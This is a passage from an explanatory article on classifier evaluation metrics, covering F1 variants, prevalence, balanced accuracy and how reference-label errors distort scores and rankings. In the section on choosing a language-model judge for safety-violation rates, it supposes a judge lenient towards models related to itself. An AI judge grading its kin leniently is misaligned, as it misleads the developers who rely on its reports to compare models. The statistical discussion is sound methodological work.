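The table also shows a weakness of F1. The classifier raises a false alarm on 5% of the negative items in the second row and on about 0.05% in the last row, but F1 does not reflect this hundredfold improvement because it ignores joint negatives. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compares many agreement statistics, treats this omission as a fundamental difference between F1 and all the others.

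### Averaging over classes

With more than two classes, an evaluator computes an F1 score for each class by treating that class as positive and all the others as negative. There are several ways to combine these scores.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores, so a class with 10 items counts as much as one with 10,000. Weighted F1 weights each class's score by the number of items in the class. Micro-F1 instead adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all the classes and puts the totals into the F1 formula.

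If each item has exactly one label and gets exactly one answer, micro-F1 equals accuracy. Every mistake is a false positive for the class that the classifier chose and a false negative for the class in the reference. The total of false positives and the total of false negatives are therefore both equal to the number of mistakes, and the formula becomes

2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × mistakes) = correct / all

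The running example has 945 correct answers and 55 mistakes, so micro-F1 is 1,890/2,000 = 0.945, the same as accuracy. Reporting both for such a task adds no information. The two can differ when items can have several labels, as when a news story belongs to several topics, or when the evaluator leaves a class such as "other" out of the totals.

Weighted F1 for the running example is 0.949, close to accuracy, because the negatives get nine tenths of the weight. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds little reason to prefer it to accuracy. It is harder to interpret, and an additional mistake can raise it. Suppose classes A, B and C have 100 items each, and a classifier gets every A right but labels every B as C and every C as B. Its weighted F1 is 0.3333. If one more A item is added and the classifier labels it B, weighted F1 rises to 0.3339, because class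 A, which the classifier handles well, now has more weight. This can't happen on a fixed test set, so the flaw matters mainly when people compare results across datasets.

### Two formulas called macro-F1

Some researchers instead calculate macro-F1 by averaging precision and recall separately over the classes and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this second version is never lower than the average of the F1 scores. The two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. For the running classifier the difference is small, with 0.867 for the average of the F1 scores and 0.874 for the second version.

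The difference between the two formulas can be as large as 0.5, though. In one of their examples, class *a* has 100 items and class *b* has 10,100. The classifier labels every *a* correctly, but it also labels 10,000 of the *b* items as *a*. It is right on fewer than 2% of the items, and F1 is 0.02 for both classes. Precision is 0.01 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and recall is 1 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*. Average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so their harmonic mean is also 0.505. The second formula gives this high score because it combines the high precision of *b* with the high recall of *a*, although neither class has both.

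The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. Opitz and Burst used both formulas to score random guessers on 1,000 simulated datasets in which one class made up 95% of the items. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.69. They recommend the average of the F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to say which formula they used.

Opitz looked at 42 papers describing shared tasks, competitions where teams build classifiers for the same data. Macro-F1 was the most common measure, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for the measure they used. One team reported that it had tuned its system to one of the two versions of macro-F1 without knowing that the organisers would score it with the other.

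### F1 depends on the mix of items

F1 depends on how common the positive class is. With prevalence p, it can be written as

F1 = 2 × p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + p + (1 − p)(1 − specificity)]

The bottom line is the share of items that the classifier calls positive plus the share that are positive. As positives become rarer, the false alarms among the negatives come to dominate it. The running classifier keeps its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 in every row below:

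| Share of positive items | F1, positive class | F1, negative class | Macro-F1 | F1, positive class, of a program that calls everything positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

Macro-F1 also varies with the class proportions and is highest when the classes are balanced. Classifiers with the same skill may have an F1 of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.26 on another.

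The last column follows from the definitions. A program that calls everything positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). No one can expect to score higher without looking at the items, because calling a random share q of them positive gives an F1 of about 2pq/(p + q), which grows with q. At 90% prevalence, calling everything positive scores 0.947, slightly above the 0.945 of the classifier in the running example.

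Powers found this problem in programs that label words by part of speech. In the data, "water" was a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. A program that always answered "noun" had a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% for nouns, so its F1 was 0.95. According to Powers, developers commonly raised their F-scores by replacing a principled method with this kind of guess. Weighting precision and recall differently would not have helped, since every average of 90% and 100% lies between the two.

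F1 depends on prevalence, as do precision, kappa and many other measures. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated 22 measures at two prevalences with sensitivity and specificity fixed, and 11 of the measures changed.

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, examined the effect of prevalence on model rankings, using five types of machine-learning model and 156 simulated data scenarios with different prevalences. Measures that depended less on prevalence ranked the models more consistently. They also gave steadier scores, which follows almost by definition. The most consistent measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUC requires a graded score for each item, so it doesn't suit a classifier or human expert that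 only answers yes or no.

### Classes with few items

Per-class F1 is also uncertain when the class is small. The classifier in the running example has an F1 of 0.77 on a test set with 100 positive items. If evaluators drew new test sets of the same make-up, about 95% of the resulting F1 scores would fall between 0.71 and 0.82. With 10 positive and 90 negative items, the range would be roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

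Even a large test set gives uncertain scores for a class with few items. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never mind the metrics—what about the uncertainty?*, stress that the number of items in each class matters as well as the total. If a classifier finds 9 of 10 positive items, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98, however many negatives the test set contains. Lovell and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty can easily be larger than the differences between the classifiers ranked in a benchmark.

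Macro-F1 is sensitive to single items in small classes because it gives those classes the same weight as large ones. One answer in a class of 10 items moves the average about a hundred times as much as one answer in a class of 1,000, and one wrong reference label in the small class has the same effect.

### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Two alternatives use only sensitivity and specificity. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.85 for the running classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.925 here. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the two always rank classifiers in the same order. Neither changes with prevalence if the labels are correct. A classifier that calls everything positive, or everything negative, gets a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. With several classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls,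 also called macro recall.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, argue for using these measures to choose a judge, a classifier that marks each of a language model's answers as a violation or not. Developers use a judge, usually another language model, to compare how often models misbehave, for instance by giving answers that break a safety rule. They choose the judge by testing candidates on answers that already have labels.

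Suppose a share x of a model's answers are real violations. The share that the judge marks is

marked = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

If two models differ in x by some amount, their marked shares differ by J times that amount. A real gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5 if the judge's J is 0.85, and to 5 if it is 0.5. F1 does not determine how much the gap shrinks, and Collot and colleagues call its neglect of true negatives "a fatal flaw" for comparing models.

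They give an example with two judges and 1,000 answers, of which 83 are violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations found, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1, violations | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Accuracy and both F1 scores favour Judge B. Balanced accuracy favours Judge A, which Collot and colleagues consider the correct choice.

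The case for Judge A is weaker than it appears. Judge A marks 19.6% of the answers as violations and Judge B marks 11.6%, so B's raw figure is much closer to the true 8.3%. A's higher J helps when comparing models, but A also marks more answers, so its count varies more from sample to sample. The number of answers needed to detect a given difference between two models is proportional to m(1 − m)/J², where m is the share of answers the judge marks. At 8.3% violations, Judge B needs only about 2% more answers than Judge A, and at 1% it would need fewer.

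The paper's second example gives the opposite result. Violations make up 20% of the answers. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.20 and no false alarms. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, at 0.61 against 0.60. By the same formula, detecting the same difference with the first judge would take about a third more answers.

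Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. They drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, and gave five imaginary models violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that most often put pairs of models in the right order. Each measure then picked a judge from its results on labelled examples:

| Measure | Picked the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
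| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss across different rates of violations among the labelled examples. This supports using it as the default for this job, but the size of its lead depends on the set-up. Half of all judges drawn this way are worse than guessing. F1 can give such a judge a high score if it marks nearly everything as a violation, but few developers would consider using a judge that is worse than guessing. Among competent judges, the gap between the measures is probably smaller.

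Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also holds only if each judge has the same error rates on every model's answers. A judge that is lenient towards models related to itself would distort the comparison whatever its J. Balanced accuracy is independent of prevalence only when the reference labels are right. In the FDA's example, PPA depended on prevalence because the comparison test was sometimes wrong.

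### Tasks where only the rare class matters

Collot and colleagues' objections to F1 concern a task in which both classes matter. In a search for relevant documents, the number of irrelevant documents the system correctly leaves out doesn't matter. Powers thinks a better measure always exists, but still calls F1 "not unreasonable" for people interested in only one class.

F1's dependence on prevalence can be useful. At 1% prevalence, the example classifier still has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, but 85% of its positive calls are false alarms. That matters to anyone who has to check every positive call, and the F1 of 0.26 reflects it. F1 is useful in this way only if positives are as common in the test set as they will be in use. Adding extra positives to the test set makes F1 higher than it would be in practice.

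F1 also fixes how much the two kinds of error matter. A more general version, F-beta, treats recall as beta times as important as precision:

F-beta = (1 + beta²)TP / [(1 + beta²)TP + beta² × FN + FP]

Like the running classifier, the rival makes 55 mistakes, but it misses 45 positives and raises only 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.67, against 0.77 for the running classifier. With beta at 0.5, which favours precision, the rival scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.70. That setting would suit a spam filter.

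Medical statisticians want the costs of errors to be explicit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures on whether a model that gives the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the measure is either purely statistical or weighs the costs of errors properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both. Youden's J and balanced accuracy also did not meet both criteria, since they treat sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

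Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often operate more extensively when the risk is at least 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated. Among 894 women, the model flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours. If nine false positives count as much as one true positive, the 164 false positives offset about 18 true positives, leaving a "net benefit" of 396/894, or 0.44. The model's probabilities were too low on average. When the researchers corrected them, measures of how accurate the probabilities are improved, but F1 and balanced accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse.

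### Opitz's comparison of the measures

Opitz compares the common measures by five properties. A measure is monotonic if a correct answer never lowers it and a mistake never raises it. It is class-sensitive if its value depends on which class an answer belongs to, and decomposable if it is an unweighted average of scores for each class. The other two properties are independence from prevalence and a known upper limit on the score from guessing.

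| Measure | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Independent of prevalence | Known ceiling for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (micro-F1) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Macro recall (balanced accuracy) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Macro-F1, average of F1 scores | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Macro-F1, from averaged precision and recall | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
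| Weighted F1 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Kappa and MCC | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Macro recall is the only measure with all five properties, but it isn't the best one for every purpose. Someone who has to check every alarm needs a score that falls when the class becomes rarer and a larger share of the alarms are false, and a score that is independent of prevalence doesn't do that. Opitz doesn't name a best measure, and sees macro-F1 as a compromise that rewards both success in every class and overall correctness on the dataset at hand.

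A 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral shows how a ranking can depend on the choice of metric. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, 66.4%. Its recalls for the three classes were also much closer together, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, compared with 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% for one of the winners.

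Opitz advises researchers to print the formula, to argue for their choice, and to report several measures, including the recall for each class if there are only a few. Per-class recall also lets readers estimate precision in a new setting:

precision = recall × expected share of the class / share of items the classifier assigns to it

If the classifier in the running example moved to a population with 1% positives and recognised positives and negatives as well as before, it would call 5.85% of the items positive. Its precision would be 0.90 × 0.01/0.0585, or 0.15. The F1 of 0.77 alone is not enough to calculate this precision.

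## What independent label errors do to each measure

Errors in the reference labels change the measures described so far by different amounts, and can change how some of them rank classifiers. The simplest case is independent errors. This means that, among items with the same true label, the classifier is equally likely to be wrong whether the reference label is right or wrong. For example, if the labels miss one in ten positive items, they miss one in ten of the positives the classifier finds and one in ten of those it misses.

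Assuming that label errors are independent makes exact calculation possible, but the assumption is strong. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) reports that several researchers consider it implausible for medical tests. It also notes that evaluators routinely approve tests on their apparent sensitivity and specificity, as a convenient substitute for the true values. The apparent and true values can be far apart even when errors are independent and the labels do not favour any classifier.

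### From the true table to the apparent one

Suppose the reference labels in the running example have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Then 10 of the 100 truly positive items are labeled negative and 18 of the 900 truly negative items are labeled positive, so 28 of the 1,000 labels (2.8%) are wrong. This rate is realistic, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets.

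The true label and the reference label together divide the items into four groups. Because the errors are independent, the classifier calls 90% of the truly positive items positive and 5% of the truly negative ones, whatever the reference label:

| True label | Reference label | Items | Classifier calls positive | Classifier calls negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 90 | 81 | 9 |
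| Positive | Negative | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Negative | Positive | 18 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Negative | Negative | 882 | 44.1 | 837.9 |

The fractions are averages over many test sets of this make-up. An evaluator sees only the reference labels, so the rows with the same reference label merge:

| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier calls it positive | 81 + 0.9 = 81.9 | 9 + 44.1 = 53.1 | 135 |
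| Classifier calls it negative | 9 + 17.1 = 26.1 | 1 + 837.9 = 838.9 | 865 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Every measure now has an apparent value. The last column gives the scores of a perfect classifier, one that always gives the true label, against the same faulty references:

| Measure | Running classifier, true | Running classifier, apparent | Perfect classifier, apparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
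| Percentage agreement | 94.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Sensitivity (apparent: PPA) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Specificity (apparent: NPA) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| F1, positive class | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.911 |

Percentage agreement falls by only 2.4 points, while sensitivity falls by 14, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement would underestimate the effect of the bad labels. The classifier appears to miss 26.1 positive items, but 17.1 of these are negative items that it got right and the reference got wrong. On average, the classifier and the label are also both wrong about 1.9 items, each of which counts as a correct classification.

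The two kinds of label error damage different measures. PPA is a weighted average:

PPA = label precision × sensitivity + (1 − label precision) × (1 − specificity)

Label precision is the share of positive reference labels that are right, here 90/108 = 0.83. The formula gives 0.83 × 0.90 + 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.76. If the only label errors were missed positives, label precision would be 1 and PPA would equal the true sensitivity. The classifier's apparent precision would still fall from 0.67 to 0.60, because some of its correct detections would count as false positives. If the only errors were the 18 false positive labels, apparent precision would rise slightly, to 0.673, and PPA would fall to 0.77. So an evaluator who knows that annotators miss positives but rarely label negatives as positive can trust PPA more than apparent precision.

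### The ceiling for a perfect classifier

The perfect classifier scores below 1 only because some labels are wrong. Its agreement is the share of correct labels. Its F1 and kappa are the scores the labels would get against the truth, since neither measure changes when the two sides are swapped. An F1 of 0.87 against these labels is therefore the best that a classifier with independent errors can expect, and the missing 0.13 does not show that part of the problem remains unsolved.

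PPA has no such ceiling, because a classifier that calls everything positive gets a PPA of 1 against any labels. A classifier can also exceed the ceiling on F1 or agreement by reproducing errors in the labels, as the 98.8% model on RVL-CDIP must have done.

McHugh and colleagues show that if a medical trial requires a PPA or NPA of 99% and the reference misclassifies 5% of patients, the trial rejects a perfect test with a probability above 99.999%. That probability depends on the size of the trial. With 100 reference positives, of which 5% on average are wrong, a perfect test would reach a PPA of 99% about 4% of the time by chance. Chance has less effect in a larger trial, so a perfect test is more likely to fail. McHugh and colleagues conclude that such a requirement makes sense only if the evaluators have ruled out errors in the reference, or have measured them and read the result against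 the limit those errors impose.

### Why rare classes suffer most

The labels above wrongly mark only 2% of negative items as positive. But there are nine times as many negatives as positives, so this 2% supplies 18 of the 108 positive labels. That share grows as positives become rarer, as it did in the FDA's example. The next table keeps the error rates of both the classifier and the labels fixed:

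| Share of positive items | Wrong labels, all items | Positive labels that are right | PPA (true sensitivity 0.90) | True F1 | Apparent F1 | Apparent F1 of a perfect classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.0% | 98% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 83% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 2.1% | 31% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The last row has the smallest overall share of wrong labels but the greatest damage to PPA. A dataset's documentation may accurately report that 98% of its labels are correct even when most of its positive labels are wrong. At 1% prevalence, the running classifier has a slightly higher PPA than the perfect one, 0.316 against 0.313, because a few of its false alarms are items that the reference also wrongly labels positive.

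McHugh and colleagues simulated screening tests in groups of 300 and 2,000 patients, with 50 ill patients in each group. The reference was equally likely to misclassify ill and healthy patients. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect test would have an apparent sensitivity, by the formula for PPA, of 0.79 in the smaller group and 0.33 in the larger one.

The same thing happens in a task with many classes, where items from a large class that are mislabeled as a small one can outnumber the small class's correct labels. Macro-F1 then falls far more than weighted F1 or accuracy.

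### Accuracy rankings

Many evaluators care less about the exact score than about which classifier is better. For accuracy, a result from Angluin and Laird gives a reassuring answer in one special case. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets it out as follows. Suppose each label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the item, and the classifier's true error rate is e. The classifier disagrees with the label if it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

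disagreement = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η)

As long as the label error rate η is below one half, ranking classifiers by expected disagreement rate gives the same order as ranking them by true error rate e. When e is 5.5% and η is 2.8%, the expected disagreement rate is 8.0%, close to the 7.9% in the running example.

The order of the classifiers can change if the labels are worse for one class, because misses and false alarms then add different numbers of mismatches. In the running example, the labels are wrong for about 10% of positives and 2% of negatives. A miss adds a mismatch if the label is right and removes one if it is wrong, so each miss adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 mismatches on average. Each false alarm adds 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. A perfect classifier has 28 mismatches, so the running classifier, with 10 misses and 45 false alarms, has 28 + 8 + 43.2 = 79.2.

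Another classifier misses 50 positives and raises 10 false alarms. It makes 60 mistakes instead of 55, but has only 28 + 40 + 9.6 = 77.6 mismatches with the reference labels. Its true accuracy is lower (94.0% against 94.5%), but its apparent accuracy is higher (92.2% against 92.1%). Labels that often miss positives make a classifier that misses positives look better. The distortion here is small enough to reverse only close rankings, but these are common at the top of a leaderboard.

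Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which each item has its own probability of a wrong label, always below one half. This is more realistic, since experts find some items harder to label than others. Mistakes on hard items lower a classifier's measured accuracy less than mistakes on easy ones, so even the simple guarantee for accuracy no longer holds when comparing two imperfect classifiers that err on different items.

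### Why balanced accuracy keeps its order

Youden's J is also the share of positive items that the classifier calls positive minus the share of negative items that it calls positive. For the classifier in the running example, this is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Wrong labels blur the two groups. Of the items that the reference calls positive, 83.3% truly are. Of those it calls negative, 1.1% are truly positive. The groups should differ by 100 percentage points in their share of true positives, and they differ by 82.2. The classifier responds only to the true class, so the difference in how often it calls items positive shrinks in the same proportion:

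apparent J = true J × (label precision + label negative predictive value − 1)

The label negative predictive value is the share of negative labels that are right, here 882/892 = 0.989. The factor in brackets is 0.833 + 0.989 − 1 = 0.822, and the apparent J is 0.85 × 0.822 = 0.70. The factor depends only on the labels and the items, so it is the same for every classifier on the test set. A classifier with a higher true J than another therefore also has a higher expected apparent J, even if the labels are much worse for one class. Balanced accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as J, so the same holds for it.

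Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved this relationship in a general form and extended it to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), whose distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. Their interest was in training, where the result means that a developer can aim for the best balanced accuracy on faulty labels without knowing how faulty they are. They also showed that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only balanced error and its multiples have this property for every pattern of label errors.

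If both classes have the same label error rate, accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as it would with correct labels, as Angluin and Laird's formula implies. If the labels miss positives at random but never mark a negative as positive, the product of precision and recall also preserves the order, a result that Menon and colleagues credit to Lee and Liu. The order holds because recall does not change and precision shrinks by a constant factor, as described earlier.

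The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) isn't a weighted sum of error rates, but on a fixed test set it also ranks classifiers in the same order against the noisy labels as against the truth. When the errors are independent, the classifier's correlation with the labels equals its correlation with the truth times the labels' correlation with the truth. In the running example, that is 0.746 × 0.851 = 0.635. The labels' correlation with the truth is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't change their order.

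These guarantees apply only to ranking classifiers on the same items and labels. If the labels' sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the factor for J is 0.89 when half the items are positive, 0.82 when 10% are and 0.31 when 1% are. Balanced accuracy computed on faulty labels therefore depends on prevalence, so comparing it across datasets is unsafe.

### How F1 and kappa can reverse

F1 has no such guarantee. Suppose a second classifier is more cautious than the one in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, so it finds 70 of the 100 positives and raises 9 false alarms. If the labels' specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.95 while their sensitivity stays at 0.90, the labels are exactly as good as the first classifier, and 55 of them are wrong.

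| Measure | Running, true | Cautious, true | Running, apparent | Cautious, apparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| F1, positive class | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| MCC | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.778 | 0.726 |

The cautious classifier has better F1 and kappa than the other classifier against the true labels, but worse F1 and kappa against the reference labels. MCC and balanced accuracy each necessarily rank the classifiers in the same order against both sets of labels, but the two orders differ because balanced accuracy gives more weight to the positives that the cautious classifier misses.

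The reversal in F1 comes from its denominator, which is the number of items the classifier calls positive plus the number the reference calls positive. The faulty labels raise the reference count from 100 to 135. This increases the denominator by 15% for the running classifier (from 235 to 270) but by 20% for the cautious one (from 179 to 214). Surplus positive labels therefore penalise a classifier more if it makes few positive calls. With the better labels of the original example, the cautious classifier narrowly keeps its lead, at 0.676 against 0.674.

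Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 on the faulty labels doesn't avoid the problem, because a different threshold may be best for the true labels. Menon and colleagues show that F1 on the true labels, like any measure built from the classifier's two error rates and the prevalence, can be computed from the faulty labels with a different formula. That formula requires the label error rates, but choosing a threshold by balanced accuracy doesn't.

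### Random errors in medical trials and spam filters

McHugh and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by simulation. They created 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, gave each a test score, and then flipped a random 5% of the reference diagnoses:

| Measure | Correct reference | 5% of reference wrong | Expected from the formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity / PPA | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
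| Specificity / NPA | 0.850 | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| AUC | 0.977 | 0.940 | 0.929 |

With 200 patients, chance could easily produce the small differences between the last two columns. Even when half of the patients are ill, sensitivity falls by four points.

They then turned to a real trial of a blood test that distinguishes sepsis from inflammation without infection. Three outside experts diagnosed each of 447 patients from the case records. For 290 patients, all three experts and the doctors at the hospital agreed, and McHugh and colleagues treated these diagnoses as correct. The test's AUC for them was 0.887. To predict the test's performance on larger groups with more doubtful diagnoses, they added random errors to the 290 at the rate that the experts' disagreements implied:

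| Patients | Estimated wrong diagnoses | Predicted AUC | Observed AUC | Predicted precision | Observed precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 290 with full agreement | 0% (assumed) | | 0.887 | | 0.509 |
| 410 with a majority diagnosis | 4.8% | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.491 | 0.533 |
| All 447 | 7.5% | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.465 | 0.538 |

The AUC predictions are close. Among patients with pneumonia or similar infections, where the estimated error rate was 14.4%, the predicted AUC was 0.679 and the observed one 0.67. The precision predictions are in the wrong direction, since precision rose as the diagnoses became more doubtful. The AUC may also have fallen because patients who divide the experts are probably harder to diagnose by any method, in which case the test itself did worse on them. McHugh and colleagues point out that the test did about as well on the 45 patients with pneumonia or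 similar infections whose diagnosis was unanimous as on unanimous cases in general. But nearly all of those 45 had sepsis, and unanimity selects the easy cases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of bad labels from that of harder patients.

Cormack and Kołcz (2009) checked the rankings on a larger scale in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. They scored 17 spam filters on 80,476 emails that had both careful labels from a competition's organisers and labels from volunteers on the web. Two sets of volunteer labels disagreed on 10% of the emails, which implies that about 5.2% of each set were random errors. They set each filter's threshold so that it appeared to misclassify spam and legitimate mail equally often. The best filter's error rate was then 1.82% by the careful labels and 6.76% by the volunteers' labels, nearly four times as high. The order of the filters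 changed a little between the two sets of labels, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

Angluin and Laird's formula predicts the best filter's error rate against the volunteers' labels well, giving 5.2% + 1.82% × 0.896 = 6.8%. The worst filter had an error rate of 5.99% against the careful labels, so the formula predicts 10.6% against the volunteers' labels, but the measured rate was 9.71%. That filter agreed with the volunteers more often than it would have if their errors were independent, perhaps because the same emails were hard for both to classify. The careful labels also contain errors, so the comparison is rough.

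Cormack and Kołcz also found one filter whose rank on AUC depended on the reference. It came first against a reference that combined the verdicts of all the filters, but about ninth against either the careful or the volunteer labels. Independent errors should have left the AUC ranking unchanged, so either the errors in the human labels were not independent of the filters' scores, or the combined reference favoured a filter that had helped to produce it.

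### How many noisy items equal one clean item

Wrong labels make the order of classifiers harder to detect even where they don't change it. The measured accuracy gap between two classifiers is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2η, so the number of test items needed to detect a given true gap grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)². This is 1.6 if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. Diochnos's chapter has the same factor in a bound on how many examples a program needs to learn from noisy labels. At 50%, the labels are unrelated to the true classes, so no number of test items is enough.

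Cheap labels let an evaluator afford more test items. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many items with noisy labels are worth one perfectly labelled item. They assumed that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller and the classifier make errors independently. They found that, for realistic error rates, the number can be "surprisingly low".

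The size of the exchange rate follows from the disagreement formula. An evaluator who knows η can recover the true error rate e by subtracting η from the disagreement rate d and dividing by 1 − 2η, which also magnifies the random variation in d. Matching the precision of one clean item then takes

d(1 − d) / [e(1 − e)(1 − 2η)²]

noisy items. For three classifiers and three label error rates, this comes to:

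| Classifier's true error rate | 2.8% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 5.5% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

Lam and Stork's optimism is justified for a mediocre classifier. If a careful label costs five times as much as a quick one that is wrong 5% of the time, quick labels are the better value for evaluating a classifier that errs on 5.5% of items. They are poor value for a very good classifier, because most of its disagreements with the reference come from errors in the reference. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3% to 7% for people sorting email, while the best filters in their field err on less than 0.5%. With 6% of labels wrong and a filter that errs on 0.5%, one clean label is worth about 16 noisy ones.

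A larger test set also cannot correct a mistaken value of η. If 2.8% of the labels are wrong but the evaluator believes that 1.8% are, the example classifier's estimated error rate approaches 6.4% instead of 5.5% as the test set grows.

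## When the classifier and the label make the same mistakes

A system that copies the reference labels of the running example gets 100% agreement and an apparent F1 of 1. But 28 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so its true accuracy is 97.2% and its true F1 is 0.87. A perfect classifier gets 97.2% agreement and an apparent F1 of 0.87 against the same labels, so it ranks below the copy. Balanced accuracy also ranks them in the wrong order, at 1 for the copy and 0.91 for the perfect classifier, although it ranks classifiers correctly when their errors are independent of the label errors.

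Many classifiers learned from labels similar to the reference labels or use the same evidence as the people who wrote them. These classifiers tend to be wrong on the same items as the reference, and the evaluator counts each shared error as a correct answer.

### How far the true error rate can be from the apparent one

When there are two classes and the classifier disagrees with the label, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Let d be the disagreement rate, η the label error rate, e the classifier's true error rate, and b the share of items on which both are wrong. The label alone is wrong on η − b of the items and the classifier alone on e − b, so

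d = (η − b) + (e − b), which gives e = d − η + 2b

An evaluator can measure d and may have an estimate of η, but cannot observe b. The classifier and the label cannot both be wrong more often than the label is, so b lies between 0 and η. If η is larger than d, b must also be at least η − d, because the classifier disagrees with the labels too rarely to avoid all their mistakes. The classifier's true error rate therefore lies between |d − η| and d + η.

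The running classifier disagrees with the reference on 7.9% of the items, and 2.8% of the labels are wrong. Its true error rate could be anywhere from 5.1% to 10.7%. If the evaluator also knows the labels' sensitivity and specificity, the number of shared errors determines the other measures too:

| Label errors that the classifier repeats | True error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
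| None of the 28 | 5.1% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| About 2 (independent errors) | 5.5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 7.9% | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| All 28 | 10.7% | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Apparent scores, in every case | 7.9% | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

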